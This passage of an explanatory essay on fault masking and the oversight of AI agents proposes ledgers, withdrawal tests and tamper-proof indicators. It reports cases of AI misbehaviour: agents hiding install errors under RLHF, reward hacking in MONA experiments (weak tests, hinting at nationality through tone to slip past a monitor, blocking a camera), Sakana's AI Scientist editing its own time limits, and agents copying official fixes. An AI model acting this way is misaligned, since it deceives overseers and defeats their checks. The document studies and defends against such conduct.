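odds of a masked fault = (0.02 / 0.98) × 1.3^n

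| Actions so far | Reviewer who keeps count | Reviewer who starts afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 11% | 2.6% |
| 12 | 32% | 2.6% |
| 15 | 51% | 2.6% |

If an investigation takes one day and finding a masked fault early saves ten, investigating is worthwhile once the probability of a fault passes 10%. The reviewer who keeps count reaches that threshold at the seventh action, while the other never reaches it despite seeing the same changes. Even at 32% the component is probably sound, so that probability justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

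This calculation assumes that the twelve actions are independent. An agent that has learned to add retries whenever it sees an error will do so in both worlds. If all twelve actions come from one such habit, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability stays at 2.6%.

For cases in between, a rule from survey statistics gives a rough answer. If the average correlation between any two actions is c, then n actions carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, twelve actions are equivalent to 3.75 independent ones, and the probability of a masked fault is only 5.2%. More actions can't raise that equivalent above five, so the probability can't exceed 7%.

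Actions can also be more informative together than apart. Suppose engineers lengthen a component's timeout in 10% of months when the component is sound and 13% when it has a masked fault, and quieten one of its alerts at the same rates. Each change then has a likelihood ratio of 1.3. In sound components the two changes are independent, so they coincide in 1% of months. In faulty components they might coincide in 4%, because the fault prompts both. The pair would then have a likelihood ratio of 4, more than double the 1.69 that comes from multiplying the separate ratios, but a reviewer who sees only one of the changes can't use this evidence.

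A single test of a different kind can provide stronger evidence than many similar actions. If withdrawal is 20 times as likely to bring the symptom back when a fault is present as when it is absent, one positive result raises the probability of a fault from 2.6% to 35%. More than eleven further independent actions would be needed to raise it as much.

### A log that leaves out the errors

A reviewer who keeps count still depends on what the record contains. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training AI models. People compare examples of a model's behaviour and say which they prefer. A program learns to predict their preferences, and the model then learns to behave in ways that the program scores highly. Earlier theory assumed that the people could see everything that happened.

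In their main example, an agent is supposed to install a driver for a graphics chip on a user's computer, and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the chip. The human evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, skip it, or install it with a command that discards error messages. If nothing about CUDA appears in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

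In an example with invented values, a successful installation is worth 6 points and looks the same in the log whether or not the agent hides errors. A failure is worth −4 if the error is visible and −5 if it is hidden, and skipping CUDA is worth 0. Half of all installations fail. When the log shows nothing about CUDA, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, and so values that log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

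| What the agent does | True average value | Value the evaluator infers |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA normally | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips CUDA | 0.0 | −1.0 |

Training favours hiding errors because the evaluator infers a higher value for that behaviour than for any alternative. That would change only if the evaluator became more than 80% sure that a log showing no errors meant a hidden failure.

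Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* of a run as the amount by which its inferred value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Here the error is 4 points whenever the agent hides a failure, and 2 points on average. *Deceptive inflation* occurs when an agent has a higher average overestimation error than the best possible agent and also looks better to the evaluator. The definition doesn't require intent, which suits the cases in the table.

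The evaluator in this model reads the whole log. Reading it more carefully wouldn't help, because a hidden failure and a skipped installation produce the same text. Likewise, closer reading of Lehman's published reports would not have revealed its use of Repo 105.

Lang and colleagues then considered a training method that accounts correctly for what the evaluator can't see. In small simulations, it led to the best behaviour in three of four settings where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A success with hidden errors left the same log as an ordinary success, so even unlimited feedback from the evaluator's choices could not have shown how much worse it was.

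Asking for fuller reports can also go wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that, when a given state of the system always produces the same observation, an agent that training wrongly favors over the best one must inflate its results, sacrifice too much to make its work look good, or both. They call the second failing *overjustification*. In their example, an agent fills the log with details the user doesn't want, because the evaluator would otherwise suspect it of skipping the work.

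### When a record can settle the question

Engineers who design monitoring for machines ask whether a record could ever reveal a given fault. They model the machine as a series of events, only some of which are recorded, and treat the fault as one of the unrecorded events. According to *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems with Uncertain Observations*, Sampath and colleagues introduced the standard test in 1995. A fault is *diagnosable* if there is some number n such that, once the fault has happened and n more events have followed, every possible history that matches the record includes the fault. Before then, a history without the fault might also match the record.

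Suppose the shop's log contains only completed and failed orders, and the retries always succeed in the end. A sound component and a failing one can then produce the same log forever, so the fault is not diagnosable. Logging each retry isn't enough by itself, because harmless network noise causes retries too. But if noise never causes more than two retries in a row, and the fault always causes three in a row within 50 orders, then 50 orders are enough to tell from the log whether the component is failing.

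Engineers can check whether a fault is diagnosable before a system goes into use. They take two copies of the model, one with the fault and one without, and look for a way to run both indefinitely while producing the same record. If there is one, the fault isn't diagnosable. A later method made this check efficient, with work that grows only as a fixed power of the model's size.

Reviewers can therefore apply the test when they review a change. An edit that stops the shop from logging its retries may leave the orders unaffected but make it impossible to diagnose a fault that could have been diagnosed before. Delay also matters, because a diagnosis is of little use if it comes after the harm, as it sometimes did for patients taking folic acid.

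The drawback is that somebody has to describe the fault in advance. An unknown defect is missing from the model, so the check can't detect it.

### Rules that stopping bad steps can't enforce

A reviewer who can only refuse steps can't enforce every rule, even with a perfect record. Alpern and Schneider explain why in *Defining Liveness* (1985), using a distinction from computer science. They treat a program's run as an endless sequence of states and a rule as the set of runs that satisfy it.

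A *safety* rule, such as "The agent never deletes customer records," requires that some bad thing never happen. If a run breaks the rule, it has done so by a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

A *liveness* rule requires that something good eventually happens, so a run can still satisfy it whatever has happened so far. "Every fault is eventually repaired" is one example. Even after a year of retries, somebody could repair the pricing component tomorrow, so the shop never reaches a point where it has broken the rule.

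Fifteen years later, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety rules. The same limit applies to code review if the reviewer can only refuse the next change. No single approval in the shop breaks the rule about eventual repair, so the engineer never has grounds under that rule to refuse a change.

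A deadline solves part of the problem. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, "nobody waits forever" is not a safety rule, but "nobody waits longer than a set number of seconds" is, because everyone can see when the time runs out. Similarly, a team could replace "every fault is eventually repaired" with "every known fault is repaired within 30 days".

A monitor can't force a repair or stop time from passing, but it could enforce a rule about changes, such as refusing any new retry, timeout or alert setting for a component with a fault that has been open for more than 30 days. This would block some acceptable work, because a few good repairs take longer than that. Schneider makes a similar point about overly strict rules, the most extreme of which permits nothing. The 30-day limit would also apply only to faults that somebody has recorded.

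Schneider's monitors can keep track of what a program has already done. One of them forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Reading and sending are both harmless alone, and the monitor has to record only whether a read has happened. A code reviewer who remembered one fact about each component, such as whether its failures had an explanation, could enforce rules that a reviewer without memory can't.

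Schneider points out that some rules can't be checked from a single run, because they depend on what would have happened in other runs. Masking seems to have the same problem. The log of a shop that uses retries doesn't show what customers would have experienced without them. A withdrawal test shows this by running the shop without retries.

### Steady results and rising effort

Control engineers have studied masking in machines for decades, because feedback produces it automatically. A feedback controller measures a result, compares it with a target and adjusts its effort until they match. Take a pump that must deliver a fixed flow of water. If its flow is its strength g times the power u that the controller supplies, and the target is r, the controller settles at:

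u = r / g

The flow is then r whatever the strength of the pump, and the power rises as the pump wears out. With a power limit of 150% of normal, the figures are:

| Pump strength | Power | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 125% | 100% |
| 67% | 150% | 100% |
| 50% | 150% (limit) | 75% |

Someone who watches only the flow won't notice the pump weakening until it has lost a third of its strength. After that the flow drops quickly, because the controller can't drive the pump any harder.

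The shop's retries follow the same formula, with the number of attempts in place of the pump's power. If a fraction p of calls fail, the component's strength is 1 − p, and with no limit on retries each order takes an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts.

Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops*, simulated a hovercraft that had to pass through five points. They recorded the commands that a healthy craft's controller sent to its two motors, then replayed them on a craft whose left motor had lost 20% of its thrust. Without feedback, the craft drifted off course, and something was clearly wrong after the second point. When the controller could correct the course, the same damaged craft reached all five points, and its route gave little sign of the fault.

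A controller can work harder without any fault, as a pump does when people use more water. Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues therefore track effort and error together in *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*. Over each short period, they total the controller's squared effort and, separately, a measure of how far the result strayed from the target. They learn from healthy operation how much error normally goes with a given amount of effort, then watch for departures from that relationship. A brief departure suggests an outside disturbance, and a lasting one suggests a fault.

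One of the tests Baldo and colleagues use adds up log-likelihood ratios from one period to the next, as the reviewer who keeps count does. In their simulations, the method found a gradual drift well before the results got visibly worse. But the simulated machine was simple, and they varied its target constantly. When a machine runs steadily at one setting, its measurements bunch together and the normal relationship is hard to learn. This is less of a problem for the online shop, because the number of orders changes through the day.

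The amount of compensation reveals a fault only if it increases as the fault grows. Retries increase automatically, and Lehman's staff increased their compensation by hand when they doubled their use of Repo 105 in eighteen months. The nurse's oxygen setting, the constant 0.27 and the quieter alert don't change as the fault gets worse, so overseers need a second sign or a withdrawal test to detect it.

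### Training each step for approval

An obvious response for AI agents is to train them so that they never gain in a later step from something they set up in an earlier one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its total reward over a whole task, so an early step gets credit for rewards that arrive later. Under MONA, each step gets credit only for its own immediate reward and for the overseer's approval. The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be and must not depend on how the step turned out. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that look sensible to the overseer.

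Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards at each step.

In the first, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, but nobody checked how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA model's, but its programs did worse on tests it had not seen.

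In the second, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical figures. The monitor almost never penalised these summaries, and the model's decisions were better than the permitted information alone would have allowed. The MONA model did only as well as that information allowed, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

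The third was a simple grid world in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first block. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view and score twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

MONA's protection disappeared when the overseer's approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, a separate fixed model made the decision, and approval for the summary depended on that model's success. The summarising model again learned to signal nationality through tone.

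These experiments are small, with only two steps per task in the language model settings, but they support the central claim that MONA removes the reward for arranging concealment over several steps, even when the overseer can't recognise the concealment. MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent will never conceal things this way, since a model may have learned to do so elsewhere. Agents also lose good strategies that no overseer would have understood in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for early 2025 systems and advise developers to improve their monitoring first.

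A reviewer who judges each action separately would still approve most of the cases in the table. The engineer approved the retries because they looked useful, and they were. An agent trained with MONA would have earned that approval in the same way, without planning to hide anything. MONA limits an agent to steps that its overseer thinks are good, and masking actions are a problem because competent overseers think they are good. MONA also doesn't help when several people or agents each contribute one sensible step.

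The method still allows for a better-informed overseer. Approval for a step can't depend on what the step later causes, but it can take into account everything that happened before it. An overseer who knew that the pricing component's failure rate had tripled could disapprove of two more retries, and the agent would learn from that disapproval.

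## How oversight of whole trajectories could work

MONA allows for a better-informed overseer, but someone has to collect the information and be able to act on it. The design below is a proposal, not a working system. It has seven parts, most of them adapted from the methods of the auditors, doctors and engineers in the earlier cases. To show what each part would do, suppose the online shop takes 5,000 orders a day and its agent proposes the same changes as before: two retries, two more when the pricing component gets worse, a longer timeout, stored prices and a quieter alert.

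### A ledger of open faults

The engineer approved the first retries without leaving any record that the component's failures were unexplained. A fault ledger would supply one. It lists suspected faults by component, so that it still works when several agents or people make the changes. Any change that relieves an unexplained symptom opens an entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Delivery pricing |
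| Symptom | 10% of calls fail |
| Suspected fault | Unknown |
| Masking actions so far | Up to two retries |
| Owner | A named engineer |
| Evidence needed to close | A cause, a repair, and failures below 1% with retries off |

When the agent asks for two more retries, the reviewer sees this entry next to the diff.

A low error rate on the dashboard isn't enough to close the entry. Someone has to find the defect, repair it and show that the symptom doesn't return when the masking actions are turned off. They can also undo the repair in a test copy of the system. If the failures return there, the repair was preventing them, and their absence wasn't just chance.

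*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an AI monitor that keeps a similar list. Before the agent starts, a language model writes down what the task requires and what evidence would show that each requirement has been met. When a later step seems to meet a requirement, the monitor treats that step as a candidate until it passes fixed criteria, so a step that only resembles verification doesn't count as progress.

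Oversight needs rules for what counts as sufficient evidence. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) reports a case in which two AI judges scored an agent's answer at least 0.85 out of 1, although the agent had never opened the document that the answer depended on. Flynt's software checks the record of what the agent did. An agent that claims an event never happened must have searched the places where the event would have left a trace. An agent that claims one event caused another must have found both events and an identifier that links them, such as a ticket number, because closeness in time isn't enough.

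Under the first rule, "no pricing failures since Tuesday" would count only if somebody had checked for failed first attempts as well as failed orders. The second rule is weaker, because two events can share a ticket number without one causing the other. The shop would still need to test the repair with retries turned off.

The main drawback is clutter, because many retries deal with harmless network noise and people will stop reading a ledger with hundreds of entries that lead to no repair. The team therefore needs a second way to close an entry, as "no defect worth repairing", when the failures are rare, steady and spread across many components. The entry should reopen if the failures become more frequent.

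### Action levels for compensation effort

A ledger contains only what somebody has entered, whereas the number of attempts per order rises by itself as the component gets worse. The team can decide in advance what to do when it reaches certain levels:

| Attempts per order | Component failure rate, with two retries | Component failure rate, with four retries | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 4.8% | Open a ledger entry |
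| 1.20 | 17% | 17% | Owner investigates within a week |
| 1.35 | 27% | 26% | Further masking needs a second approval |

Raising the retry cap barely changes how bad the component must get before it reaches each level. The cap would have a larger effect if the threshold were set on the failures customers see.

In the shop, the first two retries bring the figure to 1.11, which opens an entry. As the component keeps getting worse, the figure passes 1.20 and then 1.35, so the owner is already investigating when the agent asks for more retries.

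Chance alone would rarely push the daily figure past these levels. With 5,000 orders a day and two retries, it would usually stay within 0.01 of 1.11. But a network problem lasting one afternoon could push it past a level, and an engineer might then spend a day investigating a problem that had already ended. A weekly average would reduce these false alarms but give a later warning.

The team would also have to watch the average waiting time and the number of stored prices in use, because the other changes shift some of the evidence into those measures. Measuring effort gives no warning when the masking action, such as the quieter alert, stays the same as the fault grows.

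### Withdrawal tests

A withdrawal test also works for fixed masks. For retries, the team may be able to calculate the failure rate without them from the log, without inconveniencing anyone, because the first attempt at each order shows what would have happened with no retry. That rate may be too high if the retries are overloading the component, in which case only a real withdrawal will show how the component behaves without them.

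A real test can be small. The team could turn off every masking action for 20 orders during a quiet hour and count two or more failures as a return of the symptom. If network noise is the only cause of failures and 1% of calls fail, the chance of two or more failures is less than 2%. If the component fails on 30% of calls, the chance is more than 99%, but about six of the 20 customers would see an error. The team should therefore replay copied orders on a test system instead if the fault also appears there.

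Masking actions can cover for one another. Leaving aside the longer timeout, these are the shop's figures once everything is in place and the component fails on 30% of calls:

| What the team withdraws | Customers see failures on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.024% of orders |
| The stored prices | 0.24% |
| The last two retries | 0.27% |
| The stored prices and the last two retries | 2.7% |
| The stored prices and all four retries | 30% |

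A team that looked for failures above 1% and withdrew only the stored prices, or only the last two retries, would conclude that nothing was wrong. The team needs to withdraw everything at once to see whether there is a fault, and then withdraw one action at a time to see how much each was hiding. Doctors have the same difficulty with dechallenge when they change two drugs at once.

Some withdrawals are too dangerous to try. Nobody should take oxygen away from a sedated patient to see how well they are breathing, or switch off a cache that keeps a database from collapsing. In such cases, overseers have to rely on a second sign. As with the constant 0.27, a positive result shows that the system depends on the action, but not that the action is wrong.

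### A limit on workarounds, and what to do in an outage

The withdrawal test provides the common unit needed to set a combined limit on the shop's workarounds. This unit, the *hidden failure rate*, is the share of orders that would fail with every masking action turned off, minus the share that customers see fail now.

Suppose the team sets a limit of 10 percentage points. The first two retries hide 9.9 points, so they pass. When the component gets worse, the same two retries hide 27.3 points, so the agent's next request needs a second approval. Because the limit measures how much each action conceals, four small changes could use up as much of it as one large change. The limit doesn't cover the quieter alert, which hides failures from engineers but not from customers.

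While that approval is pending, customers see failures on 2.7% of orders instead of 0.24%, or about 123 more failed orders a day. Waiting could be far more harmful in a serious outage. Engineers who run online services commonly restore the service first and look for the cause afterwards, and a rule that stopped them would do more harm than the masking.

So the limit should govern what happens after the emergency. The agent may add the retries immediately, as long as it updates the ledger and sets a review date, perhaps 48 hours later. It should also save any logs and memory contents that a restart would erase, because quick workarounds often destroy evidence of the fault. At the review, someone other than the agent either assigns the repair or renews the workaround.

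If nobody responds by that date, the system should alert a more senior person and leave the retries in place, because removing them automatically would bring the outage back. An agent could abuse this exception by calling everything an emergency. To limit that, the team could allow only one emergency exception per ledger entry and send any second request to a person. Similarly, a second concession on a troubled European loan changes how the bank must report it.

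### An indicator the agent can't change

The shop's agent could edit the alert, and when it lengthened the timeout, it also changed which calls counted as failures. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a more blatant example from tests of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past their time limits, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limits instead of making the experiments faster.

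At least one measurement should therefore be something the agent can't alter. In the shop, a small program belonging to another team could request a delivery price every minute, with the original timeout and no retries, and save the results where the agent can read but not change them. If the component fails on 30% of calls, this program will record about 430 failures a day, whatever the agent does to the checkout.

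The program must also reject stored prices. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which checks on a connection to an outside service passed because they reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. An AI monitor that traced the records found only the reused response and reported that nobody had verified the live connection.

Edits to detectors need stricter review than ordinary changes because they affect what every later reviewer can see. Teams could require a second person to approve any edit that makes an alert, test or log less sensitive, including the longer timeout. But some alerts are too noisy, and an engineer who is woken every night shouldn't have to wait a week for approval. One compromise is to silence the alert but keep checking the old threshold in the background, so the ledger records how often the alert would have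 gone off.

### A trigger for stalled progress

An entry could stay open for months even if everybody followed these rules. For stalled work, Nguyen suggests calling in a person when the target measure stops improving steadily, but that wouldn't help in the shop, where the error rate kept improving.

The trigger should instead depend on what the team knows about the fault. For example, it could go off after two weeks without new evidence about the cause, or after three changes to the component that produce no such evidence. The shop's agent would have reached the second limit with its third change. A person would then read the entry from the beginning and decide whether to order a withdrawal test, give the problem to someone else or accept the fault and say so.

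Hard faults can take longer than two weeks, so some of these reviews will interrupt good work. An agent could also keep resetting the trigger with trivial findings, so the person who owns the entry should decide what counts as new evidence.

### What AI monitors find in long records

With a busy agent, all this can produce far more records than a person can follow. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is now typical to use one frontier agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes ordinary mistakes among the things a monitor may need to catch, and warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

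Based on AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Monitors are better at detecting that something went wrong than at locating the step where it happened. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 596 agent trajectories with an average of 24 steps. In the risky ones, an agent that nobody had attacked made a mistake with potentially serious consequences, such as transferring money without confirming the recipient. Most of the trajectories were synthetic, and the scores below come from that part. They combine how many of the problems a monitor found with how many of its reports were right, and a perfect score is 100. A monitor got credit for locating a step if it was off by no more than three steps.

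| Task | Best model | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the trajectory is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and name the kind of failure (five kinds) | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Find them and name the exact kind (twelve kinds) | 36.7 | 73.2 |

Giving the monitors more computation for reasoning didn't reliably help. When they were given only the trajectory up to the first risky action, the best detection score was 64.4, and most models were biased towards calling the work safe. This makes it harder to step in before the damage is done.

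The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so newer ones may do better. Finding the exact step may also matter less for masking, where there may be no bad step. In the shop, it would be enough for a monitor to name the pricing component. But Wang and colleagues left out ordinary software bugs, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a monitor would name the right component.

SilentSwap, one part of the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, comes closer. It uses 100 software projects with detailed documentation, each with five behaviours changed in ways that the existing tests don't catch. For example, a program that was supposed to score answers by exact match accepted similar answers instead. The monitor had to find the changes by comparing the code with the documentation.

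The best score for explaining what had changed was 0.73 out of 1, and the best for identifying the responsible code was about 0.61. Both scores came from monitors that received organised evidence, with related pieces linked.

SilentSwap tests whether a monitor can detect something wrong even when the tests pass, which is half the problem. It doesn't directly test whether a monitor can detect that an unresolved fault is being masked, because nobody has relieved a symptom and there is no sequence of changes to follow. A direct test could use pairs of trajectories in which an agent makes the same series of workarounds, once for a faulty component and once for a sound one on a noisy network. The monitor would have to use the surrounding evidence to tell the two apart, and a monitor that objected to every retry would do no better than chance.

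### Long records and summaries

Monitors perform worse on longer records. In another part of the same benchmark, monitors read 100 real sessions between people and coding agents and tried to identify a decision that the user later objected to. Averaged over three models, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the figure for the longest third to 53%.

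The decline differs between models. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their results on short sessions predicted this. A team should therefore test its monitor on transcripts as long as the ones it will read. When the transcript contained no information that could settle the question, accuracy stayed at about 50% at every length, from 2 turns to 64.

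The usual way to shorten a record is to have a model summarise it, but summaries can drop evidence or introduce mistakes. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which is about how agents shorten their own working memory, points out that a reader can't detect these errors from the summary alone. The same must be true for an overseer, so each line of the fault ledger should link to the original log entries, and the overseer should check a few of them. This takes much less time than reading everything.

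### Judging each step or the whole

A monitor could also judge each step as it happens, with the earlier steps in view. Yeadon and colleagues compared this with reading the finished work, using the same eight AI monitors and physics solutions as in their tests with reference answers, but without giving the monitors those answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching faulty solutions and passing sound ones, and on which chance is 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.614 when judging step by step and 0.637 when reading whole solutions. They located the first mistake in 20% of faulty solutions step by step and in 26% when reading the whole.

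The difference is small and has more than one possible cause, since the stepwise monitors couldn't see the later steps or the conclusion. But if a single objection is enough to flag a trajectory, stepwise review will flag more sound trajectories as they get longer, because every extra step is another chance of a false alarm. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a monitor would flag 21% of sound trajectories with 24 steps and 91% of those with 240.

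How much this matters depends on the monitor. When they read step by step, Claude Fable 5 wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound solutions and the weakest monitor flagged about 82%. The weakest monitor did even worse when it read whole solutions, so accumulated false alarms weren't its main problem.

He and colleagues found a much larger advantage for judging a trajectory against its task. They tried nine measures of individual steps, such as how uncertain a model was about each one, on trajectories in which every action used legitimate tools but the work departed from what the user had asked for. Given one bad trajectory and one good one, the best of these measures identified the bad one 73% of the time. Scores for whether the agent had kept to its role, goal and evidence identified it 97% to 99% of the time. The two approaches differ in what they measure as well as in how much of the trajectory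 they cover, and the bad trajectories imitated attackers, so the gap could be much smaller for honest workarounds.

### Comparing groups of runs

A monitor can also fail because nobody has told it what to look for. Some agents on SWE-bench, a test of bug repair, looked up the official fix in a project's version history and copied it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the problem only after reading a report that described it.

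Hodoscope is a tool that leaves the judgement to a person. It collects actions from two or more groups of runs, such as different models on the same test. A language model summarises each action in general terms, leaving out project-specific details, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others, and a person reads examples from those areas.

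Zhong and colleagues tried this on three collections with over 63,000 actions in total. A person following the tool's suggested order would reach the first confirmed misbehaviour within about four actions. Random order would take 6 to 23 times as much reading. The tool also uncovered a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite removed code: the original code was still in the version history. After the maintainers fixed this, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

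The shop could compare its components in the same way. Suppose 40% of changes to the pricing component adjust retries, timeouts, stored data or alerts, compared with 8% for other components. That cluster would stand out even if nobody had decided beforehand that retries were suspicious.

This works only if the groups differ, so an agent that adds retries to every component would leave nothing to highlight. General summaries could also hide the direction of a change, making raising the cap from two to four look the same as lowering it. Hodoscope therefore seems more useful for deciding which ledger to open than whether a fault is present.

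### The price of false alarms

Even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms if hidden faults are rare. When it read whole solutions without a reference answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of the faulty ones and passed 96.1% of the sound ones. Suppose a monitor did equally well on 1,000 components' trajectories, 20 of which hide a fault:

| | Hidden fault | No hidden fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
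| Flagged | 15 | 38 | 53 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 942 | 947 |

The monitor can still be worthwhile even though only 28% of its flags are right. If each investigation again takes one day and finding a fault early saves ten, the team spends 53 days and saves about 145. If only two components in 1,000 hid a fault, the team would spend about 40 days to save 15. With these figures, the monitor saves more time than it takes when at least six components in 1,000 have a hidden fault.

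A second check helps more than a slightly better monitor would. If a symptom is 20 times as likely to return under a withdrawal test when there is a fault as when there isn't, a positive test raises the probability of a fault from 28% to 88%, provided the two checks don't make the same mistakes. The team can then reserve the slow investigation for components that fail both checks. However, a weak withdrawal test, such as one that leaves another mask in place, would miss some real faults.

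These error rates come from physics solutions, where the mistakes were written out. A masked fault may leave much weaker evidence, so a monitor for real trajectories would probably miss more than five of the 20. Repeated reviews would also add false alarms. If the monitor reviewed the same fault-free component weekly, with an independent 3.9% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have an 87% chance of flagging that component at least once in a year.

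### Reviewers who see the fault and approve anyway

A reviewer may notice a fault and then let it go because the results look good. Yeadon and colleagues tested how much a supposedly correct answer could sway seven of their monitors. They took 177 cases in which a monitor had located the first mistake exactly without seeing a reference answer. The monitors passed only two of these faulty solutions when given the true answer, but 98 when told that the solution's own wrong answer was correct.

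In a related test, the monitors received their own earlier verdicts and then the true answer. For solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the monitors withdrew correct objections 19 percentage points more often than when they were simply asked to reconsider. This estimate comes from only 24 solutions.

In the shop, a failure rate of 0.024% could have a similar effect on a reviewer who has started to wonder about the pricing component. As a precaution, the reviewer could read the ledger and the effort figures first and write down whether the fault still seems to be present. They would then see the dashboard, and would have to give a reason for changing their mind. This takes a few minutes per review. It may not help human reviewers as much as the experiments suggest, since the subjects were AI models checking physics.

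Reviewers can also be right to approve a change after finding a fault, as they often are with the second pair of retries during an outage. The review form should therefore have separate questions for whether to accept the change and whether the fault is still open. If the form has only an approve button, a reviewer who wants to help today's customers must also appear satisfied with the component.

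### Authority to stop the work

An overseer who finds a fault must be able to act on it. Passi and Singh, who studied scientists working with AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, say that effective oversight requires people to understand what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a small problem becomes serious. They point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

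The ledger, the action levels and the tests are meant to show the overseer when to act, but the overseer also needs the authority to act. Lehman's financial controller raised concerns about Repo 105, and the transactions continued. In the shop, the engineer could refuse a change but could not make anyone repair the component. An overseer there would need the power to freeze the agent's changes to one component, order a withdrawal test and assign an engineer to the repair.

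A freeze should be narrow enough that the agent can carry on with the rest of the shop and still use the emergency exception on the pricing component. Most flags are false, so a flag alone shouldn't stop the work, but a flag followed by a positive withdrawal test usually should.

This part of the design probably uses the most resources, because it takes skilled people away from work that produces visible improvements. Passi and Singh advise organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Without these, overseers mainly serve to take the blame. The shop's engineer approved each of the agent's changes for good reasons, and would be the first person anyone asked about the outage.
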